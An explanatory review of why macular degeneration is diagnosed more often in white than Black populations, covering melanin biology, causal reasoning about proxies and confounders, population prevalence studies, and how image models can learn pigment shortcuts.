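# Race as a proxy in macular degeneration risk: pigmentation, ancestry and skin-tone shortcuts in medical image models

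## The disease, the pigments of the eye and the meaning of a proxy

Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) damages the macula, the small central area of the retina that people use to read, drive and recognise faces. It is a leading cause of vision loss in older adults, although it usually spares side vision and so does not cause complete blindness. Doctors diagnose AMD more often in people of European descent than in people of African descent, and a common explanation is that dark pigment protects the eye. To test that explanation, researchers need to know which pigment is involved, which layer of the eye holds it, and what else differs between people grouped as "white" or "Black". A similar problem has since appeared in computer models that diagnose disease from photographs of the eye and skin, because pigment is visible in the photographs.

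### What goes wrong in the macula

The retina is the sheet of light-sensing tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensing cells, the photoreceptors, are either cones, which give colour and fine detail, or rods, which work in dim light. The macula provides sharp vision because cones are densely packed in the fovea, a small pit at its centre. A ring of densely packed rods surrounds the fovea. The retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a single layer of pigmented cells, lies behind the photoreceptors. A thin sheet called Bruch's membrane separates the RPE from the choroid, a layer full of blood vessels that feeds the outer retina.

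The RPE keeps the photoreceptors alive. Photoreceptors constantly shed the worn tips of their outer segments, the parts that catch light, and RPE cells swallow and digest the debris. A complete renewal of the outer segments takes about eleven days, according to *Specialised features of melanosomes in health and disease* (Doncheva, Eden and Futter, 2025). RPE cells also carry nutrients in from the choroid and waste out to it, and they recycle the vitamin A compound that photoreceptors use up when responding to light. Because mature RPE cells do not divide, each one does this work for life, and what it fails to digest builds up inside it with age as a waste material called lipofuscin.

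Drusen are the first visible sign of AMD. They are yellow-white deposits, mostly of fats and proteins, that collect between the RPE and Bruch's membrane and appear as pale spots in a colour fundus photograph (a photograph of the back of the eye). They are not proof of disease. The review *Non neovascular Age-related macular degeneration* (2026) notes that otherwise healthy older people can have them, as can people with several other conditions. Diagnosis therefore depends partly on their size. *A new perspective on AMD pathogenesis* (2026) sets out a classification in which early AMD means medium-sized drusen, 63 to 125 micrometres across, with no disturbance of the RPE's pigment. Intermediate AMD means drusen larger than 125 micrometres, pigment abnormalities, or both. "Pigment abnormalities" here means local damage, in which patches of RPE pigment have clumped or thinned out, and is unrelated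 to how dark a person's eyes are overall.

Late AMD takes two forms. In the dry form, geographic atrophy, patches of RPE and the photoreceptors above them waste away, usually over years. In the wet form, abnormal blood vessels grow into or under the retina and leak fluid and blood, and patients can lose central vision quickly. Doctors treat wet AMD with injections that block a growth signal for blood vessels. Geographic atrophy had no treatment until 2023, when US regulators approved two drugs that slow its spread but do not restore sight.

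Doctors use "dry" both for geographic atrophy and for all AMD without abnormal vessels, including the early and intermediate stages, which causes some confusion. The common statement that 80 to 90 per cent of AMD is dry makes sense only in the broader use, because most of those people do not have geographic atrophy. Dry AMD at any stage can turn into wet AMD.

Early AMD causes no symptoms, and intermediate AMD may cause none either. A person with medium-sized drusen who never has an eye examination has the disease but no diagnosis, which matters in any comparison of diagnosis rates between populations.

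### Melanin and the other pigments

Melanin is the dark pigment of skin and hair. In the eye, it is found in the iris, the ciliary body (a ring of tissue behind the iris), the choroid and the RPE. Cells store it in small packets called melanosomes. It occurs as brown-black eumelanin and as lighter, yellowish or reddish pheomelanin.

Two separate cell lineages make the eye's melanin. The pigment cells of the choroid and of the front part of the iris come from the neural crest, an embryonic tissue that also gives rise to the pigment cells of skin and hair. The RPE comes from the same embryonic tissue as the retina. Julian, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025) note in *Pigmentation and Retinal Pigment Epithelium Thickness* that skin makes melanin throughout life, whereas the RPE makes nearly all of its melanin before or shortly after birth. The amount of melanin in the RPE then declines with age.

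This difference in origin goes with a difference in how much pigmentation varies between people. Hu, Simon and Sarna (2008) write in *Role of Ocular Melanin in Ophthalmic Physiology and Pathology* that the RPE is densely pigmented in people of every race and eye colour, while the amount and type of melanin in the iris and choroid vary with both. Even a blue iris has a dark layer at the back, and eye colour depends on the melanin in the tissue in front of it. The number of pigment cells in that tissue is much the same in everyone, but the size, density and make-up of the melanosomes inside them differ. Dark-eyed people also tend to have more melanin in the choroid, with a higher share of eumelanin.

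The standard reference on pigment at the back of the eye is old and small. Weiter, Delori and colleagues (1986), in *Retinal pigment epithelial lipofuscin and melanin and choroidal melanin in human eyes*, measured 38 eyes from Black and white donors and found that melanin differed between the groups in the choroid but not in the RPE. This complicates any simple account of pigment and AMD, because much of the damage occurs in the RPE, where melanin seems to differ least between the populations whose AMD rates people want to explain. Melanin could still be protective, since the iris and choroid could matter too, but dark skin does not by itself show that the RPE is well protected.

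Macular pigment is a different substance from melanin. It consists of lutein, zeaxanthin and meso-zeaxanthin, yellow compounds that derive from food, especially leafy greens. It lies in front of the RPE, is densest at the fovea, and absorbs blue light before that light reaches the photoreceptors. A person can have a great deal of melanin and little macular pigment, or the reverse. The two are easy to confuse, in measurement as well as in terminology. *Melanin Correction Is Essential for Quantitative Autofluorescence-Based Measurement of Macular Pigment* (Sharifzadeh, 2026) argues that a common optical method of measuring macular pigment also picks up melanin, because the method relies on a glow from lipofuscin in the RPE and melanin absorbs some of the same light. Sharifzadeh has a patent on a correction, so independent checks of the argument would be useful, though the basic optics are not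 controversial.

### Five ways to describe a person

Race and ethnicity are social categories, and researchers usually obtain them by asking people. Race tends to group people by appearance and presumed descent, and ethnicity by shared origin, culture or language. The categories vary by country and change over time. UK Biobank, a British health study of half a million volunteers, counts "Chinese" separately from "Asian", whereas an American form would put both under "Asian". In March 2024, the United States changed its federal standard, merging race and ethnicity into a single question and adding a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Ocular Oncology, Retinoblastoma (ArMOR)* (2024). An Egyptian American's recorded category can therefore change from white to Middle Eastern or North African without any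 change in her eyes.

Genetic ancestry is the set of populations from which a person's DNA descends. Geneticists estimate it by comparing the person's DNA with samples from reference populations, and they report the result as proportions rather than a single category. The proportions can describe the whole genome or one stretch of it (local ancestry). Someone whose genome is mostly of West African descent may still have inherited a particular gene from a European ancestor, and for a disease that depends on that gene, local ancestry is the relevant measure.

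Skin tone is the colour of the skin, which an instrument can measure from reflected light. Fitzpatrick skin type is a six-step scale of how skin responds to sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which hardly ever burns. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick began the scale in 1975 as a guide to safe doses of ultraviolet treatment, but many people now use it to classify skin by colour.

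Race, genetic ancestry, skin tone and eye pigment often match, which is why people treat them as interchangeable, but they can differ widely in someone with albinism. A woman whose grandparents were all born in Nigeria may have oculocutaneous albinism, an inherited failure to make melanin in skin, hair and eyes. Her genetic ancestry is West African and she may well describe herself as Black, but her skin is very pale. If her albinism results from loss of tyrosinase, the enzyme that controls the first step in making melanin, her retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) lacks melanin as well. A risk calculator that used her race to estimate her pigment would overestimate it, and one that guessed her ancestry from a photograph of her arm would get her ancestry wrong.

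### A causal diagram

The US National Eye Institute's patient guide, *Age-Related Macular Degeneration (AMD)*, lists three things besides age that go with a higher risk: a family history of the disease, smoking, and being "Caucasian". Smoking acts on the body, whereas a family history is a sign that a person may have inherited certain genes or grown up with certain habits. Being "Caucasian" is an even less direct indicator, and the list doesn't explain what links it to the macula. The diagram below shows the possible links. A dashed line means that two things go together, for whatever reason. An arrow means that one thing affects another, and a question mark means that the effect is possible but unsettled.

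```
population label  - - - -  melanin
population label  - - - -  other inherited variants
population label  - - - -  environment
population label  - - - -  access to care

melanin                   ---?-->  disease
other inherited variants  ------>  disease
environment               ------>  disease
access to care            ---?-->  disease

disease                   ------>  image
melanin                   ------>  image
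image                     ------>  recorded diagnosis
access to care            ------>  recorded diagnosis
```

A population label is any racial, ethnic or ancestry category that someone has assigned to a person. "Environment" covers smoking, diet, sunlight and everything else that happens to a body after conception. Two arrows leave access to care because care may change the course of the disease, for instance through the supplements that doctors recommend at the intermediate stage, and access also determines whether anybody looks for drusen. The dashed lines summarize a good deal of history. Relatives share pigment genes and other genes, so descent ties the label to both. The label can also have effects of its own, since how others classify and treat a person can influence where that person lives and which clinics they can reach.

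A proxy is a variable that predicts an outcome because it correlates with a cause, whether or not it is a cause itself. The population label is a proxy for everything its dashed lines connect it to. A proxy can be useful when nobody has measured the cause. But proxies fail for individuals who differ from their group's average, like the woman with albinism, and for whole populations when the correlation changes, as it would if one group gave up smoking sooner than another.

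A mediator is a step between a cause and the disease. If melanin does protect against AMD, it mediates the effect of pigment genes, because the genes change the amount of melanin and the melanin changes the risk. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlated even when neither affects the other.

Some invented numbers show how large a false effect a confounder can produce. Suppose that melanin has no effect on AMD, and that a gene variant unrelated to pigment raises the risk from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Half of population A and a tenth of population B carry the variant, so the average risk is 4 per cent in A and 2.4 per cent in B. Suppose also that 10 per cent of A and 90 per cent of B have dark eyes, that the two populations are equal in size, and that eye colour and the variant are unrelated within each population. A researcher who pools the two populations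 will find a risk of 3.84 per cent in light-eyed people and 2.56 per cent in dark-eyed people, so light eyes appear to raise the risk by half. Ancestry is the confounder, since it affects both eye colour and the chance of carrying the variant. Comparing light and dark eyes within each population removes the false effect.

Adjusting for a mediator, by contrast, can remove the effect a researcher wants to measure. A researcher who wants the total effect of pigment genes on AMD but compares only people with equal amounts of melanin will remove the effect that acts through melanin. Whether to adjust for a variable depends on its place in the causal diagram, which statistics alone cannot determine.

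Diagnostic image models learn from large sets of images, each paired with a doctor's diagnosis, and they can come to rely on any feature that predicts that diagnosis. A shortcut, which belongs to the lower part of the diagram, is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. For example, if a hospital takes its AMD photographs from a retina clinic with mostly light-eyed patients and its healthy photographs from a screening programme with mostly dark-eyed ones, a model can score well by using the background colour of the fundus instead of the drusen. It will keep scoring well on new photographs from the same two places, but it will fail at a clinic where healthy and diseased eyes are equally dark.

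Even if melanin protected the eye, background pigment would still be a shortcut for diagnosis. A pale fundus might then indicate a higher chance of AMD, much as grey hair does, but neither is a lesion, and a doctor who asks whether an eye has drusen wants an answer based on the drusen. By contrast, a tool that forecasts who will develop AMD in ten years' time can legitimately use a real risk factor, even one that is not a sign of disease.

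When a population label predicts AMD, one question is how much of the prediction comes from melanin and how much from other genes, environment and care. A separate question is how an image model uses the same information when the pigment is visible in its photographs. Melanin could mislead a model even if it has no effect on AMD, and it could protect the eye strongly without misleading a model that diagnoses from drusen alone.

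## How often AMD occurs in different populations

Prevalence is the share of a population that has a disease at a given time, and incidence is the share that develops it over a given period. To measure either for AMD, researchers photograph the retinas of a sample of residents, so that the results don't depend on who visits a doctor. Trained graders then use fixed rules to identify drusen, pigment abnormalities and late disease. The graders usually know nothing about the person, although the background colour of the fundus may give them a hint.

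### The multi-ethnic US figures

The most quoted American comparison comes from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), a study of artery disease that recruited adults in six US communities and added eye photographs at its second examination. *Prevalence of age-related macular degeneration in 4 racial/ethnic groups* (Klein, Klein and colleagues, 2006) reported on 6,176 participants aged 45 to 85. Technicians used a 45-degree digital camera in a darkened room, where pupils widen without eye drops. Graders then scored the photographs for drusen and other signs of AMD, using a modified version of the standard Wisconsin system. The study found AMD of any kind in 2.4 per cent of Black, 4.2 per cent of Hispanic, 4.6 per cent of Chinese and 5.4 per cent of white participants.

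Those percentages count early and late disease together. The table below separates the two. Its early-disease figures come from *Increased Caucasian Prevalence of Medium and Large Drusen, Focal Pigment Abnormalities* (Solomon and Bressler, 2007), a review of the American studies. Its counts of people come from *Global prevalence of age-related macular degeneration and disease burden projection* (Wong, Su and colleagues, 2014).

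| MESA group | People graded | Any AMD | Early AMD | Late AMD (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,583 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% (4) |
| Hispanic | 1,274 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 0.2% (3) |
| Chinese | 691 | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% (7) |
| White | 2,299 | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.6% (13) |

The rates are low partly because the definition was strict. A person with a few medium-sized drusen and no pigment abnormality did not count as a case, but would have early AMD under the classification in the previous section. Age also strongly affects prevalence. Among people aged 75 to 84, the prevalence of any AMD ranged from 7.4 per cent in Black participants to 15.8 per cent in white and Chinese participants.

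Researchers often express such gaps as an odds ratio. The odds of a disease are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. For a rare disease, it is close to the ratio of the risks. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds ratio for early AMD in Black compared with white participants was 0.45 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.67). The gap varied by sign of disease, and Solomon and Bressler give odds ratios of 0.74 for large drusen and 0.22 for clumped retinal pigment. The photographs could explain some of this difference, since a dark clump may be harder to see against a dark background.

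The evidence on late AMD is much weaker. Only 27 people in the study had it, and the differences between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance.

Fisher, Klein and colleagues (2016) followed the same participants for about eight years in *Incidence of Age-Related Macular Degeneration in a Multi-Ethnic United States Population*. After standardisation to the age and sex mix of the US population, early AMD developed in 5.3 per cent of white, 4.5 per cent of Chinese, 3.3 per cent of Hispanic and 1.6 per cent of Black participants. The figures for late AMD were 4.1, 2.2, 0.8 and 0.4 per cent, but these are based on only 34 cases. About a third of participants with usable first photographs had no usable second set because they had died, declined or had no gradable images, and those who returned were younger and healthier. Fisher, Klein and colleagues also quote the 2.4 and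 5.4 per cent as early AMD, but the original paper reports them for any AMD.

### Baltimore, Salisbury and Barbados

Friedman, Katz and colleagues (1999), in *Racial differences in the prevalence of age-related macular degeneration*, examined 5,308 Black and white people aged 40 or over in East Baltimore. They widened the pupils with drops and took stereoscopic photographs, which are pairs taken from slightly different angles so that a grader can see depth. This method shows more than the one used in MESA.

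Drusen at least 64 micrometres across were equally common in white and Black participants, at about 20 per cent, but more serious signs were more common in white participants. Among people over 70, 15 per cent of white and 9 per cent of Black participants had large drusen, and 7.9 and 0.4 per cent had pigment abnormalities. Solomon and Bressler count 35 cases of late AMD among 2,913 white participants and 4 among 2,395 Black participants. The white participants were older on average, which exaggerates the difference, but their odds of late AMD were still 4.4 times those of Black participants after adjustment for age, sex and smoking (confidence interval 1.5 to 12.4).

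None of the 243 Black participants over 70 had late AMD. At the rate for white people of that age, 2.1 per cent, about five cases would be expected. The probability of finding none would be less than 1 per cent, so chance is a poor explanation. Solomon and Bressler raise the possibility of survivor bias. If Black people with late AMD tended to die sooner than white people with it, fewer of them would be alive at 75 to be photographed.

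A study in Salisbury, Maryland, focused on people aged 65 to 84, in whom AMD is more common. Solomon and Bressler report that 56 per cent of its 1,854 white participants and 54 per cent of its 666 Black participants had drusen of at least medium size. Large drusen were present in 16 per cent of white participants and 11 per cent of Black participants. The racial gap in Salisbury would therefore be almost absent if AMD were defined by drusen of at least medium size, but clear if it were defined by large drusen only.

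Early AMD was common in the Black population sampled by the Barbados Eye Study. Schachat, Hyman and colleagues (1995), in *Features of age-related macular degeneration in a black population*, took stereoscopic photographs of a random sample of Barbados-born citizens aged 40 to 84. Wong and colleagues list 561 of 3,344 people (17 per cent) with early AMD and 19 (0.6 per cent) with late AMD. The rate of early AMD was eight times that among Black participants in MESA. Ancestry and environment may differ between the Caribbean and the United States, but the studies also differed in their cameras and use of eye drops, so it would be unwise to attribute the whole difference to biology.

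Follow-up in Barbados also found that early disease was common and late disease rare. *Nine-year incidence of age-related macular degeneration in the Barbados Eye Studies* (Leske, Wu and colleagues, 2006) reported new early AMD in 12.6 per cent of participants and new late AMD in 0.7 per cent. The figure for late AMD was 2.3 per cent among those aged 70 or over. Late AMD is not rare in every African population. Wong and colleagues list 38 cases among 3,304 Kenyans aged 50 and over, or 1.2 per cent. This is twice the rate among white participants in MESA, although MESA included people from the age of 45.

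### Worldwide estimates, dry and wet

Wong and colleagues pooled 39 population studies with 129,664 participants. They included only studies that graded photographs using a recognised system, and they adjusted the estimates to a common age range of 45 to 85. Their estimates for geographic atrophy, the late dry form of AMD, use a smaller set of studies.

| Ancestry group | Early AMD | Late AMD | Any AMD | Geographic atrophy |
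|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 11.2% | 0.50% | 12.3% | 1.11% |
| Hispanic | 9.9% | 0.32% | 10.4% | 0.16% |
| African | 7.1% | 0.28% | 7.5% | 0.14% |
| Asian | 6.8% | 0.37% | 7.4% | 0.21% |

For any AMD, the difference between European and African groups had a Bayes factor of 31, meaning the data were 31 times as probable if the groups differed as if they did not. For late AMD the factor was 3.7, which is much weaker support. Each pooled percentage is also uncertain. The interval around the European figure for any AMD, for example, runs from 6 to 23 per cent.

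In the last column, the European figure for geographic atrophy is twice the figure for late AMD as a whole, even though geographic atrophy is one kind of late AMD and so cannot be more common. This is probably because only eight of the 39 studies separated the two late forms, and those eight had more late disease than the rest. The column is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for estimating how many people have geographic atrophy. Europeans had several times as much of it as any other group.

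Wong and colleagues found no difference in the prevalence of wet AMD between ethnic groups, but results vary between individual studies. In Baltimore, 15 white and 2 Black participants had wet AMD. In Salisbury, the rates were 1.7 per cent in white and 1.1 per cent in Black participants, a difference that chance could explain, whereas geographic atrophy was clearly more common in white participants, at 1.8 against 0.3 per cent. The first MESA photographs showed wet AMD in 0.22 per cent of white and 0.19 per cent of Black participants, but over the next eight years it developed in 1.1 per cent of white participants and no Black participants. A large American trial of nutritional supplements found higher odds of wet AMD in white than in non-white participants, but it recruited through specialist retina clinics, so its figures also reflect who reaches such clinics. The gap between Black and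 white populations is therefore more consistent for geographic atrophy than for wet AMD.

Broad labels can also hide differences in AMD rates. The meta-analysis *Clinical risk factors for age-related macular degeneration* (2010) compared late AMD in white people with all other groups combined and found no clear difference, with an odds ratio of 0.91 in prospective studies. Such a comparison combines Chinese participants, who had the highest rate of late AMD in MESA, with Black and Hispanic participants, who had the lowest. Rates also vary among people labelled "Asian". In the studies that Wong and colleagues pooled, any AMD affected 1.6 per cent of people in Beijing and 12.9 per cent in the Japanese town of Hisayama, where the survey started at age 50 rather than 40. *A Comprehensive Health Screening Program Reveals the Prevalence of and Risk Factors* reports a prevalence of 15.4 per cent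 among 73,574 people over 30 at a Korean health-screening centre.

### Wet AMD in Chinese participants

In the first MESA photographs, late AMD was most common in Chinese participants, and the difference from white participants was largest for the wet form. Klein and colleagues calculated that the odds of wet AMD were 4.3 times as high in Chinese as in white participants. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.3 to 14.3, because there were so few cases. The wet AMD prevalence of 0.22 per cent in white participants amounts to about five people, and only seven Chinese participants had late AMD of either form.

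With so few cases, two or three wrong diagnoses could produce much of the effect, and two other diseases could plausibly cause such errors. In polypoidal choroidal vasculopathy, abnormal vessels beneath the RPE end in small balloon-like swellings that leak or bleed. In a colour photograph, the blood and fluid can look just like wet AMD. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by injecting a dye that shows the vessels of the choroid, a procedure poorly suited to surveys of thousands of healthy people. Wong and colleagues write that the condition is much more common in Asians than in Europeans and that most population studies could not reliably diagnose it, so their own estimate of late AMD in Asians may be too high. Specialists disagree about whether it is a separate disease or a form of wet AMD, so some of the excess depends on how AMD is defined.

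The MESA investigators also suspected that severe short-sightedness, or high myopia, contributed to the wet AMD recorded in the Chinese group, Retina Today reported. A very short-sighted eye is too long, which stretches and thins the retina and choroid. New vessels can then grow through the damaged tissue and bleed, as they do in wet AMD. High myopia is more common in Chinese than in white populations, so a grader who cannot tell the two conditions apart will record more wet AMD in the Chinese group.

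Neither suggestion has been shown to explain the MESA result, but later evidence gives little reason to think that Chinese people have four times the risk. During the follow-up, fewer Chinese than white participants developed late AMD (both forms combined), and the 21 new cases of wet AMD were too few to compare the groups.

### Photographs and medical records

Many recent estimates use medical records or insurance claims instead of photographs. These cover millions of people at little cost, but a person counts as a case only after a doctor has examined the retina, recognised AMD and recorded the diagnosis. Early AMD has no symptoms, so whether it is recorded depends heavily on whether the person has routine eye examinations.

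Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 older people, 1,000 of whom have AMD. In group A, 70 per cent have had an eye examination, compared with 40 per cent in group B. People with AMD are no more likely than others to have been examined, and doctors recognise 80 per cent of the cases they see.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases examined | 700 | 400 |
| Cases recorded | 560 | 320 |
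| Recorded prevalence | 5.6% | 3.2% |

The records show 75 per cent more AMD in group A, although the true rates are identical. If group B had only 800 cases, the records would contain 256 of them, and a true A-to-B ratio of 1.25 would appear as 2.2.

Counting only people who had an examination removes the false gap in this example, because 8 per cent of those examined in each group have a recorded diagnosis. This method fails if people in group B see an eye doctor only when their sight deteriorates, since those examined would then be more likely to have AMD than the rest of their group. Recorded rates of late wet AMD should be less distorted, because most people who suddenly lose central vision seek help if they can get it.

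Some people have their eyes examined less often than others. Sommer, Tielsch and colleagues (1991), in *Racial differences in the cause-specific prevalence of blindness in east Baltimore*, found many unoperated cataracts among younger Black residents and elderly residents of both races, and interpreted this as underuse of eye care. Between 2016 and 2022, only 52 to 55 per cent of people with diabetes on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, had their yearly eye screening. Atta (2026), in *5 Things to Know About Diabetes-Related Eye Disease Awareness Month*, adds that socioeconomic deprivation predicted lower attendance. The screening is for diabetic eye disease, but a doctor examining the retina may also notice drusen.

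Photographic surveys avoid this bias, though they have others. The national survey in *Prevalence of age-related macular degeneration in the US population* (2011) graded images of both eyes from 5,553 people aged 40 and over and estimated the prevalence of any AMD at 6.5 per cent. Some earlier surveys photographed only one eye, without eye drops. One of these, the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities Study, missed about 36 per cent of people with early AMD in this way, by its investigators' estimate. Missed cases lower the measured rate in every group, but they need not affect comparisons between groups unless unclear images or refusals are more common in one group.

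The newest American estimates, from T.Y. Alvin Liu and colleagues in March 2026, combine national photographic surveys and other population studies with Medicare and commercial insurance claims, according to HealthDay's *Prevalence of Blinding Retinal Conditions High in the United States* (2026). The Ophthalmologist's *New Analysis Maps Who’s Most Affected by Retinal Disease* (2026) describes wide variation by race, sex and region. Some of that variation may reflect differences in diagnosis where the estimates draw on claims. Claims-based prevalence can also differ widely by place alone. *The Impact of Social Determinants of Health on Ocular Diseases* (2025) gives Medicare-based prevalences of 9.6 per cent for Erie County and 6.6 per cent for Monroe County, both in western New York.

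*Elevated prevalence of age-related macular degeneration* (2026) reports AMD serious enough for referral in 48 per cent of patients photographed at a low-income urban practice, and in 39 per cent of those aged 50 to 54. Only 312 of 1,150 eligible patients took part. They resembled the others in age, sex and race, but people worried about their eyes may have been more likely to join, which that comparison would not reveal. The 48 per cent figure is a reason to look for undiagnosed AMD in poor districts, but it is not a credible estimate of prevalence there.

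Other recent studies address different questions. In *National, regional, and provincial prevalence of age-related macular degeneration in China*, Wu, Shan and colleagues (2026) model how prevalence varies within China. *Global burden of vision impairment due to age-related macular degeneration* (2025) covers vision loss, which depends on treatment as well as on how many people develop the disease.

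### Differences that known risk factors do not explain

MESA photographed everyone by the same method, so unequal diagnosis cannot account for its gap between Black and white participants. When Fisher and colleagues adjusted only for age and sex, the odds of developing early AMD were 70 per cent lower in Black than in white participants. Adjusting also for smoking, weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, medicines, long-sightedness and one variant in each of two known risk genes reduced the difference only to 67 per cent. They left income and education out of the final model because neither was closely enough associated with early AMD.

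That result does not show that the remaining 67 per cent is biological or that pigment causes it. The analysis had no data on melanin in the eye or exposure to sunlight, and two gene variants are a small part of what people inherit. A single questionnaire also gives only a rough measure of a person's smoking or income over sixty years. The surveys show that AMD, and geographic atrophy in particular, is less common in the Black populations studied than in the white ones, but they do not identify the cause.

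## Whether melanin protects against AMD

Melanin could protect the macula in at least four ways. It could absorb stray light, neutralise reactive molecules or limit the build-up of lipofuscin, and the chemical steps that produce it could send a protective signal to the RPE. Laboratory work supports each idea to some degree. But a process that works in the laboratory may be too weak to matter over seventy years in a living eye, or it may depend on pigment that hardly varies between people. Showing that melanin protects against AMD therefore also requires evidence that people with more pigment develop less AMD than otherwise similar people with less.

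### Light, free radicals and metals

Light enters through the pupil, crosses the transparent inner layers of the retina and strikes the photoreceptors. They absorb some of it, and the rest continues into the RPE and then the choroid. Melanin in the iris stops light from leaking in around the pupil. Melanin in the RPE absorbs light that has already passed the photoreceptors and would otherwise scatter back through them. Melanin in the choroid absorbs much of what remains.

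Apart from reducing scattered light, a pigmented layer can shield only what lies behind it. RPE melanin therefore does little to keep direct light off the photoreceptors. Choroidal melanin varies much more between populations, but it lies behind the RPE, which AMD damages. Doncheva and colleagues describe a partial exception in which, after exposure to light, motor proteins carry melanosomes to the top of the RPE cell and into thin extensions that reach up between the photoreceptors. In two inherited diseases, choroideremia and a form of Usher syndrome, this transport fails and the retina degenerates. It is unclear how much of the damage comes from misplaced melanosomes, and so whether their shielding matters, because the same genetic defects also disrupt the disposal of photoreceptor debris.

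The screening account also assumes that light contributes to AMD. Connell, Keane and colleagues (2009), in *Risk Factors for Age-Related Maculopathy*, list lifetime sunlight exposure only as a possible risk factor. The risk factors they found consistent across studies were age, smoking and family history.

Melanin could protect against AMD even if sunlight does not contribute to the disease. Free radicals are molecules with an unpaired electron, so they react readily with nearby fats, proteins and DNA. Melanin can make them less reactive by accepting or donating single electrons. It also binds metal ions, including iron. Unbound iron converts hydrogen peroxide, an ordinary by-product of metabolism, into the far more destructive hydroxyl radical, and melanin can reduce this harm by binding the iron.

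*Functional polymorphisms in pigmentation-related genes MC1R and DCT* (Reinisalo, Helisalmi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which RPE cells with little eumelanin tolerated oxidative stress poorly, and others in which mice had both low eumelanin and retinal degeneration. The mice had lost *Otx2*, a gene that affects much of the eye's development, so something other than the lack of pigment may have harmed them. The type of melanin may also matter. Reinisalo and colleagues describe cells rich in pheomelanin, the lighter kind, that had more oxidative damage than other cells even without ultraviolet light. If that holds in the eye, two people with equal amounts of melanin could have different levels of protection.

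### Lipofuscin, and melanin in old age

Lipofuscin collects in the lysosomes, the acidic compartments where RPE cells digest photoreceptor debris. It contains by-products of the vitamin A cycle, and when light strikes them in the presence of oxygen, they turn into toxic compounds that can inflame and eventually kill the cell. Lipofuscin can also make the lysosomes less acidic, which slows their enzymes and lets more waste build up.

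The evidence that melanin limits this process comes from mice with the gene defect of Stargardt disease, an inherited condition in which lipofuscin accumulates early and fast. These mice accumulate more lipofuscin if they are also albino. Doncheva and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a virus to restore tyrosinase, and with it melanin production, in the albino mice, and the excess lipofuscin then fell. In a related experiment, chemicals that generate superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen, sped up lipofuscin breakdown only where melanin was present. The proposed explanation is chemiexcitation, in which reactive oxygen raises electrons in melanin to a high-energy state and that energy helps break down lipofuscin.

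The mouse experiment is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers added melanin and the outcome changed. However, it compared no melanin with some, in animals with an extreme build-up of lipofuscin. RPE melanin seems to differ little between human populations, so the result is of little use for judging whether having slightly more is protective.

Melanin may also become harmful with age. *A G-Protein Coupled Receptor and Macular Degeneration* (Figueroa and McKay, 2020) estimates that the macular RPE loses about 30 per cent of its melanin with age. In people over 90, almost every melanosome has lipofuscin or other material around it. Light makes the lipofuscin in these mixed granules produce reactive oxygen, which degrades the neighbouring melanin. Degraded melanin absorbs less light, captures fewer radicals and becomes more reactive when light strikes it. Chemiexcitation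 also destroys melanin. Since the adult RPE makes little or no new melanin, melanin's protection could decline at about the age when AMD begins, and the remaining pigment could add to the damage.

Doncheva and colleagues note that the build-up of the mixed granules matches the age at which AMD begins more closely than that of lipofuscin alone. Many changes in an ageing eye would show a similar match, so this is only a hint.

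Low pigment in a diseased eye can also be a result of AMD rather than a cause. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the layers of the retina, sometimes shows bright specks that predict progression to late AMD. These specks are immune cells containing melanin, which they may have acquired by swallowing dying RPE cells or taking pigment from living ones. A study that measured RPE melanin only after people had developed AMD could therefore find less of it in patients even if the initial amount had no effect on their risk.

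### L-DOPA and the receptor GPR143

Figueroa and McKay propose that the protection comes from a by-product of making melanin rather than from melanin itself. Tyrosinase first converts the amino acid tyrosine into L-DOPA, which doctors also prescribe for Parkinson's disease. Pigment cells release some of the L-DOPA, and it binds to GPR143, a receptor on the surface of RPE cells. The RPE then releases more PEDF, a protein that supports nerve cells and restrains blood vessel growth, and less VEGF, the growth signal that wet AMD injections block. It also stops releasing exosomes, tiny packets of protein and RNA that may encourage vessels to grow.

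McKay's group tested part of this sequence by blocking tyrosinase in cultured human RPE cells, so that the cells could not make L-DOPA, and then comparing the release of PEDF and VEGF with and without added L-DOPA. The changes were reproducible, but Figueroa and McKay describe them as modest. The effect on exosomes was much larger.

The hypothesis would explain why people with ocular albinism have the same visual defects as people who make no melanin, including a poorly formed fovea and misrouted nerve fibres. They have a faulty *GPR143* gene, but the colour of their RPE is normal or nearly so. The affected nerve cells do not use any of the genes that cause albinism, so some signal from the RPE must influence them during development. The hypothesis could also be consistent with the finding that RPE melanin hardly differs between Black and white eyes. L-DOPA passes easily through tissue, and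 Figueroa and McKay argue that its exact source does not matter as long as it is close by.

The main difficulty is that an eye makes nearly all its RPE melanin before or shortly after birth, but AMD develops six or seven decades later. Figueroa and McKay suggest that a little tyrosinase activity may persist, or that the receptor may be slightly active without L-DOPA. Doncheva and colleagues consider the adult source of L-DOPA unclear and possibly unrelated to melanosomes. If adult L-DOPA does not depend on pigment, it could protect against AMD without explaining any difference in risk between dark and light eyes.

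The population surveys also fit the hypothesis only loosely. VEGF and exosomes act on blood vessels, so stronger signalling should reduce wet AMD in particular. But the gap between Black and white participants was most consistent for geographic atrophy, which does not involve abnormal vessels. PEDF might explain some of that gap, because it also supports nerve cells.

The evidence from patients comes from people who took L-DOPA, mostly for Parkinson's disease. Researchers searched two sets of records from the Marshfield Clinic in Wisconsin, covering 20,000 and 17,500 people, and an insurance database of about 15 million. People without an L-DOPA prescription were diagnosed with AMD at an average age of about 71, compared with 79 for people with a prescription. For wet AMD, the averages were 75.8 and 80.8.

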